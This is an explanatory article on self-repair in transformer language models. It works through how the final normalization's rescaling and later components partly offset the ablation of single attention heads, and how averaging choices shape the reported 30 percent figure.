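# Layer normalization and small sets of MLP neurons as sources of self-repair in language models

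## Background: direct effects, ablation and the gap called self-repair

When a researcher removes one component of a trained language model, the output often changes by less than that component had been contributing, because later steps of the computation make up some of the loss. This effect is called self-repair, and it occurs within a single run of the damaged model, without retraining. One known source is the final normalization, a rescaling step just before the output that amplifies the remaining signal. Another is small groups of neurons that had been cancelling part of the component's contribution and cancel less of it after the removal.

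Self-repair matters because removing part of a network is a standard way to test what that part does. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes intervening on a network's internal values as the backbone of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. When self-repair occurs, a small change in the output doesn't show that the removed component was unimportant. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the test can underrate both the removed component, because something else covers its loss, and the backup, because it did little while the model was intact.

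Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, consider the problem serious but limited. Researchers searching for a circuit (the small set of components behind some behaviour) only need to separate important components from unimportant ones, and importance is so unevenly distributed that even a large underestimate seldom puts a component in the wrong group. Borderline components can still be misclassified, and researchers would miss a component whose loss the model repairs completely.

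### The residual stream and the final normalization

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, computes a score called a logit for every token that might come next. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities.

The model carries a running vector, the residual stream, at each token position between input and logits. The stream begins as the embedding, a vector that stands for the token itself, and each layer reads the stream and adds its own output to it. The stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and all the layer outputs so far, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built their analysis on this fact in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Attention layers consist of heads, which move information between token positions. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons)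 work on one position at a time and consist of neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector multiplied by the neuron's current activation. Because heads and neurons all add to the stream, researchers can split the sum into the contributions of individual heads and neurons. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use as a test bed, has 12 layers, with 12 heads in each attention layer and 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer.

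If C₁, C₂, … are the outputs of all the components at one position, the final residual stream there is

r = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ

To turn r into logits, the model normalizes it and then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalized r.

There are two common forms of normalization. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's d entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain g and bias b:

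LayerNorm(r) = g ⊙ (r − μ)/σ + b, where μ = (1/d) Σ rᵢ and σ = √[(1/d) Σ (rᵢ − μ)²]

The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the mean and the bias and kept only the division:

RMSNorm(r) = g ⊙ r/RMS(r), where RMS(r) = √[(1/d) Σ rᵢ²]

Apart from the bias, the two give the same result when the entries of r average zero. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, the Llama models RMSNorm.

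The difference between LayerNorm and RMSNorm hardly matters for the study of self-repair. Subtracting the mean and applying the gain and bias are fixed linear operations, which Elhage and colleagues note can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The remaining step is division by a single number, the normalization scale S, which is σ for LayerNorm and RMS(r) for RMSNorm. In both cases S is proportional to the length of the stream (for LayerNorm, its length after the mean is subtracted), so the model divides a longer stream by a larger number. S also depends on every component at once, so normalization can respond to the removal of a head without any mechanism specific to that head.

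### Direct effects and the fixed scale

Once S is known, the logit of a given token is a plain sum:

logit = (C₁·w)/S + (C₂·w)/S + … + (Cₙ·w)/S + constant

Here w is the token's unembedding row, with the fixed parts of the normalization folded in. A component's direct effect, or direct logit attribution, is its term in this sum, (Cᵢ·w)/S. A head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct next token adds 0.5 to that token's logit through the direct path from the head's output to the unembedding.

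The direct effect leaves out a component's influence through later components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating early layers of Chinchilla 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, had large effects on the output, even though those layers had almost no direct effect. They influenced the output mainly through later layers, which used their results. Ablation measures the total effect, which includes both direct and indirect influence.

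The sum above holds only while S is constant. Ablating a component usually changes the length of the residual stream, which changes S to a new value, S'. The model then divides every term by S', including the terms of components whose outputs have not changed. Recomputing direct effects with S' would make this rescaling look like a small change of behaviour in every component. McGrath and colleagues therefore fixed the scale at its value in the unablated run, which makes each layer's contribution to the logits exactly linear. Rushing and Nanda follow the same convention. A direct effect then changes only if the component's own output changes, and the effect of rescaling is counted separately.

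Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. An ablation that raised every logit by 0.3 would look like 0.3 logits of repair on the correct token, even though the prediction had not changed. Both teams therefore centre the logits by subtracting their average over the whole vocabulary at each position. When a task has two obvious candidate answers, researchers often use the difference between the two answers' logits instead, which cancels any shift common to both.

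### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablating a component means replacing its output during a forward pass and letting everything after it run as usual. The choice of replacement affects the result.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. It is the simplest option, but zero is not a neutral value. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Interpretability in the Wild* that later components might rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, and they found the results of zero ablation noisy.

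They used mean ablation instead, which replaces a component's output with its average over a set of texts. This removes information that varies across the texts and keeps what is constant, so the choice of texts matters a good deal. Their task was to predict a name, and they averaged over sentences with the same grammatical template but three unrelated names. The replacement still carried the information that a name belonged in that place, but not which name.

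Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output it produced on a different text. When a head is ablated on ordinary prose, the replacement is probably irrelevant to the token in question, so its direct effect on that token is close to zero. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts and found that the ablated layer's direct effect was about zero on average but varied widely between draws, so a single draw can mislead.

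*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favours mean and resample ablation over zero ablation because they keep the model closer to its usual range of internal values. But Rushing and Nanda stress that any ablation can put the network into a state that no input could have produced, and they suspect that some apparent self-repair is a by-product of this. They worry most about zero ablation, because it tends to change the length of the residual stream, and therefore S, more than mean or resample ablation does.

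### The self-repair formula

Suppose that no later component used a head's output and that the scale did not move. Ablating the head would then change the logit by exactly the change in the head's direct effect. Self-repair is the departure from this baseline:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the correct token's logit after ablation minus its logit before. ΔDE is the ablated component's direct effect after ablation minus its direct effect before, with both direct effects computed at the unablated run's scale.

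Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token. Resample ablation reduces this direct effect to roughly zero, so ΔDE is about −0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3 logits, so the rest of the model has compensated for three fifths of the loss. A value of 0.5 would be complete repair. A higher value would mean that the correct token's logit rose after ablation, which does happen on individual tokens.

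Negative self-repair values are harder to interpret, because the same value can describe opposite situations. If a head has a direct effect of −0.5, it pushes the correct token's logit down, and without compensation, removing it would raise the logit by 0.5. If the logit rises by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. This is still compensation, because the model has moved back towards its original output. But if a head has a direct effect of +0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.8, the formula also gives −0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3. Here, later components depended on the head's output and did worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and distinguish it from self-repair. Only the sign of the original direct effect separates the two cases.

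A positive value can also include breakage. If later components restore 0.6 logits in one place and lose 0.3 in another, the formula gives 0.3, which is the net compensation and not the full size of the response. The formula also misses heads that act mainly through other heads, since these have little direct effect to repair. Rushing and Nanda list this omission as a strong limitation of their study.

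### Sequential and parallel layers

What can compensate for a head depends on what comes after it, and here transformers differ in design. In the standard arrangement, which *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023) contrasts with the parallel one, the attention layer runs first and the MLP layer then reads a stream that already includes the attention output. Writing x for the stream at the start of a block and Norm for the normalization that each layer applies to its input:

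sequential: h = x + Attn(Norm(x)), then output = h + MLP(Norm(h))

parallel: output = x + Attn(Norm(x)) + MLP(Norm(x))

In the parallel form, the attention and MLP layers read the same x, and neither receives the other's output until the next block. This design is meant to increase speed, and *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) cites a 15 percent throughput gain reported for an earlier implementation.

GPT-2 and Chinchilla 7B are sequential, while the Pythia models are parallel at every size. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) explain in *Pythia* that they kept the parallel design even for small models, despite the usual advice against it at that scale. They trained the models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same data in the same order so that researchers could compare sizes fairly.

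That decision is useful for studying self-repair. Ablating a head in the last layer of GPT-2 changes the input to that layer's MLP, whose neurons may respond. In the last layer of a Pythia model, the MLP and the other heads take their input from the stream before the ablated head's output is added, so the ablation can't affect them. Only the final normalization comes between the head and the logits, so any change in the logit beyond the loss of the head's direct effect must come from the rescaling.

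### From backup heads to separate sources

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair in 2022 while tracing how GPT-2 small handles indirect objects. For a prompt such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". A few attention heads copy that name to the output. When the researchers ablated these heads together, the model still solved the task almost as well, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, started copying the name. They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so might encourage redundancy. A year later, McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers of Chinchilla 7B on factual recall prompts. A later attention layer often increased its contribution, which they called the Hydra effect, and late MLP layers that had been lowering the predicted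 token's logit lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair.

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, whereas in 2024 Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary training text in several model families. McGrath and colleagues had already divided the compensation between attention layers and MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda added the final normalization as a third source and traced part of the MLP response to small sets of neurons. They found self-repair so noisy that they doubted it had any single explanation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) disagree. They argue that the compensating units already oppose the removed signal in the intact model, at a fixed strength, and that ablation merely removes this opposition.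 In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) returned to the indirect-object task and divided the gap into weakened suppression by certain heads, the net response of all other heads and MLP layers, and the final normalization. Both 2026 papers report a smaller role for normalization than Rushing and Nanda did, though they tested other tasks and mostly other models.

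## The algebra: how the final normalization amplifies what is left

The effect of the final normalization is easiest to isolate for a head in the last layer of a parallel model such as Pythia-160M, because no other head or MLP layer receives its output. Rushing and Nanda used this case to derive how much the normalization alone can compensate for a removed head.

### From the removed head to the logit

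Write r for the final residual stream in the unablated run, H for the head's output and H' for whatever replaces it. The stream in the ablated run is

r' = r + (H' − H)

As before, w is the correct token's unembedding row with the fixed parts of the normalization folded in. The logit may also contain a constant that comes from the normalization's bias. Ablation doesn't change that constant, so the derivation leaves it out. Before ablation the logit is (r·w)/S. After ablation it is

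logit' = (r·w)/S' + ((H' − H)·w)/S'

Both terms now have S' in the denominator, whereas the original logit and the direct effects use S. Multiplying and dividing each term by S brings the familiar quantities back:

logit' = (S/S') × (r·w)/S + (S/S') × ((H' − H)·w)/S

logit' = (S/S') × logit + (S/S') × ΔDE

Subtracting the original logit gives Rushing and Nanda's result:

Δlogit = (S/S' − 1) × logit + (S/S') × ΔDE

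The first term is the effect of rescaling the original logit. The second is the loss of the head's direct effect, which the same factor magnifies slightly. If ablation doesn't change the scale, S/S' is 1, the first term is zero, and the logit changes by exactly ΔDE.

Self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE, so subtracting ΔDE from both sides gives

self-repair = (S/S' − 1) × (logit + ΔDE)

When ablation takes the head's direct effect to zero, ΔDE = −DE, and

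self-repair = (S/S' − 1) × (logit − DE)

The bracketed term is the logit that the ablated model would produce with the normalization frozen. The normalization raises the rest of the model's contribution to the token by a fixed percentage.

For a head in an earlier layer, later components may respond as well. If D is the sum of the changes in their direct effects, the same steps give

self-repair = D + (S/S' − 1) × (logit + ΔDE + D)

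Rushing and Nanda measure D component by component and attribute the remainder to the final normalization. Ablation also changes the scales that later layers use to normalize their own inputs, but those effects show up in the layers' outputs, so they count towards D rather than the final normalization.

### Why a 2 percent change can matter

Even a scale ratio of 1.02 can matter, because it applies to the whole logit, which is usually much larger than one head's share of it. Rushing and Nanda note that a head's direct effect often counts as significant once it exceeds 1 and rarely reaches 4, while two tokens' logits can differ by 10 or more.

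In the example below, the correct token has a logit of 10, the ratio is 1.02, and the direct effect of the removed head varies.

| Direct effect of the head | Logit with frozen normalization | Logit with rescaling | Self-repair | Share of direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.00 | 8.16 | 0.16 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 9.50 | 9.69 | 0.19 | 38% |
| 0.05 | 9.95 | 10.15 | 0.20 | 398% |

The amount of self-repair barely changes between rows, but the share ranges from 8 to 398 percent. At a given ratio, the share depends mostly on how small the head's direct effect is compared with the whole logit. In the last row, the logit ends up higher than before the ablation. With these numbers, removing a head raises the correct token's logit if the head's direct effect is positive but below about 0.2. This is one reason averages of the share are hard to interpret, and why Rushing and Nanda capped it at 100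 percent on each token before calculating their figure of about 30 percent.

If a head had been lowering the correct token's logit, rescaling adds to the effect of removing it instead of compensating for it. Suppose the head's direct effect is −0.5. Removing it with the normalization frozen raises the logit from 10 to 10.5. Rescaling then raises it further, to 10.71, whereas compensation would move it back towards 10. This happens because the direction of the change from rescaling depends on the sign of the remaining logit, not on the head's direct effect.

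### When ablation shrinks the stream

All of this requires S to be larger than S', which means that ablation must shorten the residual stream, since S/S' is the stream's old length divided by its new one. (For LayerNorm, the lengths and angles below are those of the vectors after their means have gone.) Zero ablation subtracts H from the stream, and the squared length becomes

|r − H|² = |r|² − 2 r·H + |H|²

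The middle term shortens the stream if the head points in roughly the same direction as the stream. The last term always lengthens it. Write a for the length of the head's output as a fraction of the stream's length, and c for the cosine of the angle between the two. Dividing by |r|² gives

(S'/S)² = 1 − 2ac + a²

The stream therefore shrinks whenever c is greater than a/2. This condition is easy to meet because H is itself part of r. Even a head orthogonal to the rest of the stream has a cosine of a with the whole stream, twice the required value. Zero ablation lengthens the stream only when the head's dot product with the rest of the stream is below −|H|²/2.

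For example, if a head's output is 0.2 times as long as the stream and has a cosine of 0.3 with it (invented but plausible numbers), then (S'/S)² = 1 − 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.92, and the scale ratio is 1/√0.92, or about 1.043.

Suppose resample ablation replaces the head's output with a vector of the same length, at right angles to the rest of the stream. The replacement adds 0.04 back to the squared length, bringing it to 0.96, and the ratio falls to about 1.021. For a logit of 10 and a direct effect of 0.5, zero ablation would then produce 0.40 logits of self-repair, and resample ablation would produce 0.20. This difference comes entirely from the choice of ablation, since the head and the token are the same.

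When the replacement has the same length as the original output, the stream shrinks only because the original was aligned with the other components' outputs and the replacement is not. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this may explain the ratios above 1 they measured on most tokens. They expect the effect to be stronger where the head has a large direct effect, since other components are probably promoting the same token there. Under mean ablation, outputs that point in different directions partly cancel in the average, so the replacement tends to be shorter than a typical output. The scale ratio will therefore often fall between those for zero and resample ablation.

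We should expect the norm of the residual stream to shrink only under ablation. Ahmad and colleagues expand the same squared norm for an intervention that inserts the opposite of a signal instead of deleting it, and find that a strong enough insertion must increase the norm.

The table above held the ratio at 1.02 while the direct effect varied, but in a real model the two are connected, because a longer output has both a larger direct effect and a larger influence on S. For the head with relative length 0.2 and direct effect 0.5, the normalization repairs 81 percent of the direct effect under zero ablation. If the head's output were a tenth as long and its cosine with the stream stayed at 0.3, the direct effect would fall to 0.05, the ratio would fall to about 1.006, and the normalization would repair 0.058 logits, or 116 percent. The share would rise by less than half even though the direct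 effect fell by nine tenths. A share of 398 percent requires a head whose output is long enough to move S by 2 percent but nearly perpendicular to the token's direction.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured a closely related quantity on real text. For every attention head in GPT-2 small, they subtracted the head's output from the final stream and calculated how much the correct token's logit fell, once with the original scale and once with a recomputed one. No component can respond to the subtraction, because it happens after the last layer. The gap between the two results is therefore exactly (S/S' − 1) × (logit − DE), whichever layer the head is in. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average size of this gap was 49 percent of the average size of the effect calculated with the recomputed scale (95 percent confidence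 interval, 30 to 66 percent). In a copy of the model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the gap was zero, as expected from the formula.

The 49 percent is an average of absolute values, so it counts tokens on which rescaling made the damage worse as well as tokens on which it helped. It also includes the many tokens on which a given head does very little. The figure is therefore not the share of damage repaired, but it shows that the rescaling term is too large to ignore for a typical head.

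### What one common factor can and cannot do

The scale ratio is the same for every token in the vocabulary, so rescaling multiplies all logits by one positive number, apart from the constants that come from LayerNorm's bias. Researchers call this a change of temperature. Temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) presents as a remedy for overconfident classifiers, divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them. A scale ratio of 1.02 corresponds to T = 1/1.02, about 0.98.

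The final normalization can act this way in intact models too. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium with an unusually long output vector that hardly affects any logit directly. When they increased its activation, the normalization scale rose steeply and the output distribution became less certain, while the rank of the true next token stayed mostly the same. A second neuron, whose output vector points in nearly the opposite direction, lowered the scale and made the model more confident. Removing a head that had been lengthening the stream also lowers the scale.

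In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) isolated the contribution of the scale by setting neurons to their average activation, first with the scale free to change and then with it fixed. For six "entropy neurons" in GPT-2 small, fixing the scale removed a substantial part of this intervention's effect on the model's loss, and in some cases most of it. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, fixing the scale made no significant difference, evidently because an ordinary neuron changes the scale too little to matter.

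A lower temperature can restore some lost confidence. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, its closest rival has a logit of 7, and the head to be removed contributes 0.5 to the correct token and nothing to the rival. Between these two tokens, the model gives the correct one a probability of 95.3 percent. Removing the head with the normalization frozen lowers this to 92.4 percent, and rescaling the logits by 1.02 raises it to 92.8 percent.

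The recovery looks much smaller here than in the table. The correct token's own logit regains 0.19 of the 0.5 it lost, or 38 percent. But the rival's logit rises as well, from 7 to 7.14, so the margin between the two regains only 0.05, or 10 percent. Rushing and Nanda give a formula for the amount by which rescaling favours token a over token b:

(S/S' − 1) × (logit a − logit b)

With a ratio of 1.02 and a gap of 10 logits, this comes to 0.2 logits. The formula leaves out the removed head's contribution, which is reasonable when that contribution is small compared with the gap. The exact version uses the two logits after ablation with the normalization frozen.

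How important the normalization appears therefore depends on whether a study measures one logit or the difference between two. Studies of the indirect-object task measure the difference between the two names' logits, which is often small. Gong and colleagues report an original margin of 2.57 for GPT-2 small, and 2 percent of that is only 0.05. Even if the scale ratios were identical, this choice could explain part of the disagreement over the normalization's importance.

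If ablation has changed which token ranks first, rescaling can't change it back. Let the correct token have a logit of 10 and its rival 9, and remove a head that had given the correct token 2. With frozen normalization the correct token now trails by 8 to 9. Rescaling by 1.02 makes this 8.16 to 9.18. By the standard formula the correct token has received 0.16 logits of self-repair, yet the wrong token's lead has grown from 1 to 1.02, and the correct token's probability against its rival has fallen from 26.9 to 26.5 percent. (The constants from LayerNorm's bias allow a small exception, since they do not scale with the rest and could tip a near tie. With RMSNorm the order is strictly fixed.)

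For the same reason, rescaling cannot recover information that only the removed head supplied. If only that head copied the name "Mary" to the final position, amplifying the remaining stream makes the model more certain of whatever it predicts without the name.

Rescaling can also lower the correct token's logit. If the logit is below average, its centred value is negative, and multiplying it by 1.02 pushes it further down. The condition for a gain in probability is stricter, since a slight increase in scale raises a token's probability only if its logit is above the probability-weighted average of all logits. When the model is confident, that average is close to the top token's logit, so a token's logit can rise while its probability falls, as happened to the correct token in the last example.

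The common factor helps distinguish rescaling from changes in individual components. Ahmad and colleagues note that if only the scale changes, each unit's contribution to a difference between logits is multiplied by S/S'. With a ratio of 1.02, a unit that lowered the correct answer by 1 logit would lower it by 1.02. Rescaling can't make that unit support the answer, because multiplying by a positive factor doesn't change the sign, and a ratio above 1 can only increase its opposition. In anti-erasure, by contrast, the opposing neurons oppose the answer less once the head is removed. Rescaling can also change a unit's contribution only by the size of the original contribution times the difference between S/S' and 1. A neuron that went from −1 to −0.4 would have changed thirty times as much as a ratio of 1.02 allows, and in the opposite direction.

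### Whether this counts as repair

The formula for self-repair includes the rescaling term because it is part of the ablated model's actual computation. Predicting the ablated logit from direct effects alone would give the wrong answer. But the word "repair" also suggests intent, and when Rushing and Nanda discovered self-repair, they at first assumed that the models were doing it on purpose. They came to see the normalization's part as a side effect, because ablation happens to change the length of a vector that the model divides by.

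The algebra supports this second reading. The factor depends on the length of the head's output and its angle to the rest of the stream, not on what the head does. Two heads with the same geometry produce the same factor, even if one copies names and the other closes brackets. When the removed head had been lowering the correct token's logit, the factor usually increases the disturbance. Its size can also double when one standard ablation is replaced with another. A mechanism that restored a lost function should behave differently on each of these points.

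S' depends on the whole ablated stream, including any changes made by later components. An entropy neuron after the ablated head could respond to the head's absence and change the scale. That part of the rescaling would be a response by the model rather than a passive consequence of the missing vector. This can't happen when the ablated head is in the last layer of a parallel model.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that experiments meant to find which components take over a head's work either avoid zero ablation or freeze the normalization. Ahmad and colleagues would also freeze the scale in any experiment that deletes a component. Freezing the scale makes S/S' equal to 1 and the rescaling term zero, so any remaining self-repair must come from later components whose outputs have changed.

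## Ablating single heads on ordinary text: the share due to normalization

The formula gives the compensation from rescaling once the scale ratio and the logits are known, but the ratio must be measured in real models. Rushing and Nanda measured it in 2024 as part of a broader survey of self-repair, in which they ran models on ordinary text with one attention head removed at a time. Ahmad and colleagues dispute some of the survey's conclusions but call it the most systematic study of the subject.

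### Seven models and up to a million tokens

The survey covers seven models: Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B, GPT-2 small, medium and large, and Llama-7B. The text came from The Pile, Pythia's training dataset. Rushing and Nanda ran 1 million tokens through the Pythia models and GPT-2 small and medium, and fewer through GPT-2 large and Llama-7B. They describe this text as the models' full training distribution, which is literally true only of Pythia, since GPT-2 and Llama-7B were trained on other datasets.

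For each head, the researchers first ran the model normally and recorded the correct next token's logit and the head's direct effect on it at every position. They then reran the model with the head resample-ablated, taking the replacement from other text in The Pile, and calculated the self-repair for each token.

A head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so an average over all tokens would mostly reflect those where it does very little. For most of the analysis, Rushing and Nanda therefore kept only the 2 percent of tokens on which the head had its highest direct effect. With a million tokens, this leaves about 20,000 per head, and the selected tokens differ between heads.

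This selection also makes the sign of the result easier to interpret. The head pushes the correct token up on nearly all the selected tokens, so a positive value means compensation and a negative one means downstream breakage. But the results describe each head where it has the most influence, and may not hold where it contributes little or pushes the correct token down.

### Compensation on average, noise on single tokens

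Rushing and Nanda began with Pythia-1B and averaged over all million tokens. For many heads, ablation lowered the logit by less than the head's direct effect. Some of these heads were in the last layer. Pythia-1B runs attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, so no other head or MLP layer can respond to the removal of a last-layer head. This result alone suggests that the final normalization plays a part.

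On the selected tokens, many heads in the later layers of all seven models showed positive self-repair, though the amount varied considerably between heads in the same layer. Early layers showed breakage instead, as one would expect if early heads mainly supply information to later components, which do worse without it.

The compensation was also incomplete, as removing a head usually left a small but noticeable drop in the logit even when the model made up for much of the loss. The fraction restored varied. Rushing and Nanda say their data immediately rule out, for example, a rule that the model restores 70 percent of the direct effect of every late head.

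Individual tokens varied far more than the averages. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. On average, the model compensated for removing L22H11 (head 11 in layer 22, both counted from zero) and L20H6. But on some tokens it barely compensated, and on others it compensated by more than the head had contributed, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

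For the other two heads, L23H1 and L20H14, there was no clear relationship between the direct effect and the change in the logit. This is unsurprising for a head with little direct effect, but L20H14 has a substantial one on some tokens. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the model may compensate for this head almost completely. McGrath and colleagues had found a similar lack of correlation when they removed whole layers. Removing single heads did not give cleaner results, although Rushing and Nanda had suspected that it would because removing a layer was too drastic.

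Some of the scatter in these plots probably isn't self-repair. The plots compare the change in the logit with the head's original direct effect, whereas the formula uses the change in direct effect. These differ by the direct effect of the replacement, which is close to zero on average but not on every token. If a head contributes 0.5 and its replacement contributes −0.3, the logit falls by 0.8 even if nothing else in the model responds, and the plot shows this as breakage.

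L23H1 is in the last of Pythia-410M's 24 layers, so only the replacement's direct effect and the final normalization can move its points away from the line of no compensation. A plot can therefore look very noisy without any later component changing its behaviour.

Rushing and Nanda conclude from the noise that self-repair probably has no single mechanism and follows no simple rule. They may be right, but noise is weak evidence for this because a single mechanism can also have widely varying effects. Rescaling follows an exact formula, but it offset between 8 and 398 percent of a head's direct effect in the previous section's worked example. Measuring mechanisms separately, as Rushing and Nanda also did, provides better evidence that there are several.

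### How far the scale moves

Interpretability researchers often ignore the final normalization or approximate it as linear, and Rushing and Nanda had expected nearly all self-repair to come from attention heads and MLP layers. To see whether the normalization mattered, they compared its scale before and after removing L11H2, a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M.

| Replacement for L11H2's output | Selected tokens with a scale ratio above 1 |
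|---|---|
| Output on unrelated text (resample) | 90.66% |
| Average output (mean) | 98.75% |
| Zeros (zero) | 100% |

The ratios were close to 1, roughly between 0.96 and 1.06, but even a ratio of 1.02 matters, as the previous section showed.

The order of the three methods fits the geometry in the previous section. On the selected tokens, zero ablation never lengthened the stream, because L11H2 never pointed far enough against the rest of it. Resample ablation did not shorten the stream on about 9 percent of the tokens. Where the stream got longer, the normalization reduced the remaining logits instead of amplifying them.

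Rushing and Nanda chose L11H2 because it shows the effect well, so these percentages are an illustration, not an estimate for a typical head. They also looked at a few other heads. Zero-ablating L11H0, in the same layer of Pythia-160M, visibly shortened the stream even when they included all tokens, not just the top 2 percent. They say it isn't surprising that removing a last-layer head can shorten the stream by around 5 percent (a scale ratio of about 1.05), because earlier work found that the stream's length grows exponentially from layer to layer. Late components must therefore add a lot of length.

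The gap between ablation methods varies from head to head. In GPT-2 small, zero ablation changed the scale much more than the other methods for L11H3, but for another head in the same layer all three had similar effects. Zero ablation therefore tends to exaggerate rescaling but doesn't always do so. (GPT-2 is a sequential model, so the last MLP layer comes after these heads and may also have changed the scale.)

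The clearest demonstration comes from another last-layer head in Pythia-160M, which Rushing and Nanda call L11H10 in the text and L11H0 in the figure caption. They plotted the head's direct effect on the correct token's logit against the change in that logit under each kind of ablation. With zero ablation, the logit sometimes rose even though the head had been increasing it. No head or MLP layer receives this head's output, so only the normalization can have caused the rise.

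By the formula, if the correct token has a logit of 10 and zero ablation produces a scale ratio of 1.05, ablating the head raises that logit whenever the head's direct effect is positive but below about 0.48. A researcher who judged the head by this experiment alone would conclude that it had been lowering that logit.

### Dividing the compensation by subtraction

For a head in an earlier layer, later heads and MLP layers can respond as well, and their responses have to be separated from the rescaling. Rushing and Nanda did this with an accounting identity:

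self-repair = (sum of changes in later heads' direct effects) + (sum of changes in later MLP layers' direct effects) + normalization term

They measured the total self-repair and the two sums, computing all direct effects at the unablated run's scale. The normalization term is the total minus the two sums.

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.4. Total self-repair is then 0.6. If later heads increase their contributions by 0.1 and later MLP layers by 0.25, the remaining 0.25 is due to normalization. If the MLP layers instead reduce their contributions by 0.2, the heads and MLP layers together contribute −0.1, and the normalization term is 0.7, more than the total. The three parts can have different signs, so a part's share of the total can be negative or exceed 100%.

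A term found by subtraction also includes anything the other two terms leave out, such as the usually small effect of rescaling the later components' own changes. If those components add 1 logit and the scale ratio is 1.02, normalization turns this into 1.02 logits. The extra 0.02 is attributed to normalization, even though it would not exist without the later components' response.

More importantly, later components can change the final scale by responding to the ablation. The identity includes the resulting effect on the logit in the normalization term. For early heads, this term therefore measures the effect of the new scale but doesn't show what caused the scale to change.

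If the calculation omits a component, treats a constant differently in the logits and in the direct effects, or loses precision through rounding, the resulting error is also counted as normalization. Gupta and colleagues, who use nearly the same identity, give some reason to think that such errors can be small. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, their three sources of compensation add up to within 0.004 logits of the total, and they attribute the remainder to the normalization's bias.

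The previous section gave a formula for the term using the scale ratio and the logit, so a researcher who records both scales can calculate the term directly and compare it with the remainder.

Rushing and Nanda plotted the normalization term for six of the seven models, leaving out Llama-7B. They used resample ablation and each head's top 2 percent of tokens. Measured in logits, the term had a significant effect in the later layers. This is plausibly because the residual stream grows through the layers and late heads tend to write longer vectors, which can change the stream's final length more.

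### How averaging produces 30 percent

The study's best-known figure, around 30 percent, is the share of a head's direct effect that normalization offsets. For each selected token, Rushing and Nanda divided the normalization term by the head's direct effect in the unablated run. They set negative shares to 0 and shares above 100 percent to 100 percent, then averaged the results. For most models, the averages in many layers were around 30 percent.

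They clipped the shares because a token with a direct effect close to zero can have an enormous share, and a few such tokens can determine the average for a whole head. In a version of the plot without clipping or token selection, the vertical axis runs from −15,000 to 15,000 percent.

But clipping has a large effect on the answer. The four tokens below are invented to show how much:

| Token | Direct effect | Normalization term | Share | Clipped share |
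|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 1.125 | 0.15 | 0.925 | 0.3 |

The plain average of the shares is 92.5 percent, almost all of it due to token D. Clipping brings the average down to 30 percent, even though no token has a share near 30 percent. Dividing the average normalization term by the average direct effect instead gives 0.15/1.125, or about 13 percent. Gupta and colleagues also calculate total repair as a ratio of averages. This ratio gives more weight to tokens on which the head has a larger direct effect, and tokens with tiny direct effects can't dominate it.

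None of these summaries is the only correct one. The ratio of averages estimates how much of a head's combined contribution the normalization replaces. The clipped average weights every selected token equally and estimates how much of the loss the normalization covers on a typical token, counting overshoot as full coverage and any worsening as none.

Clipping normalization's share at zero hides the tokens on which normalization adds to the damage. Suppose normalization offsets 60 percent of the direct effect on half the tokens and increases the damage by 60 percent on the other half. If the direct effects are equal, its average contribution is zero, but the clipped average is 30 percent.

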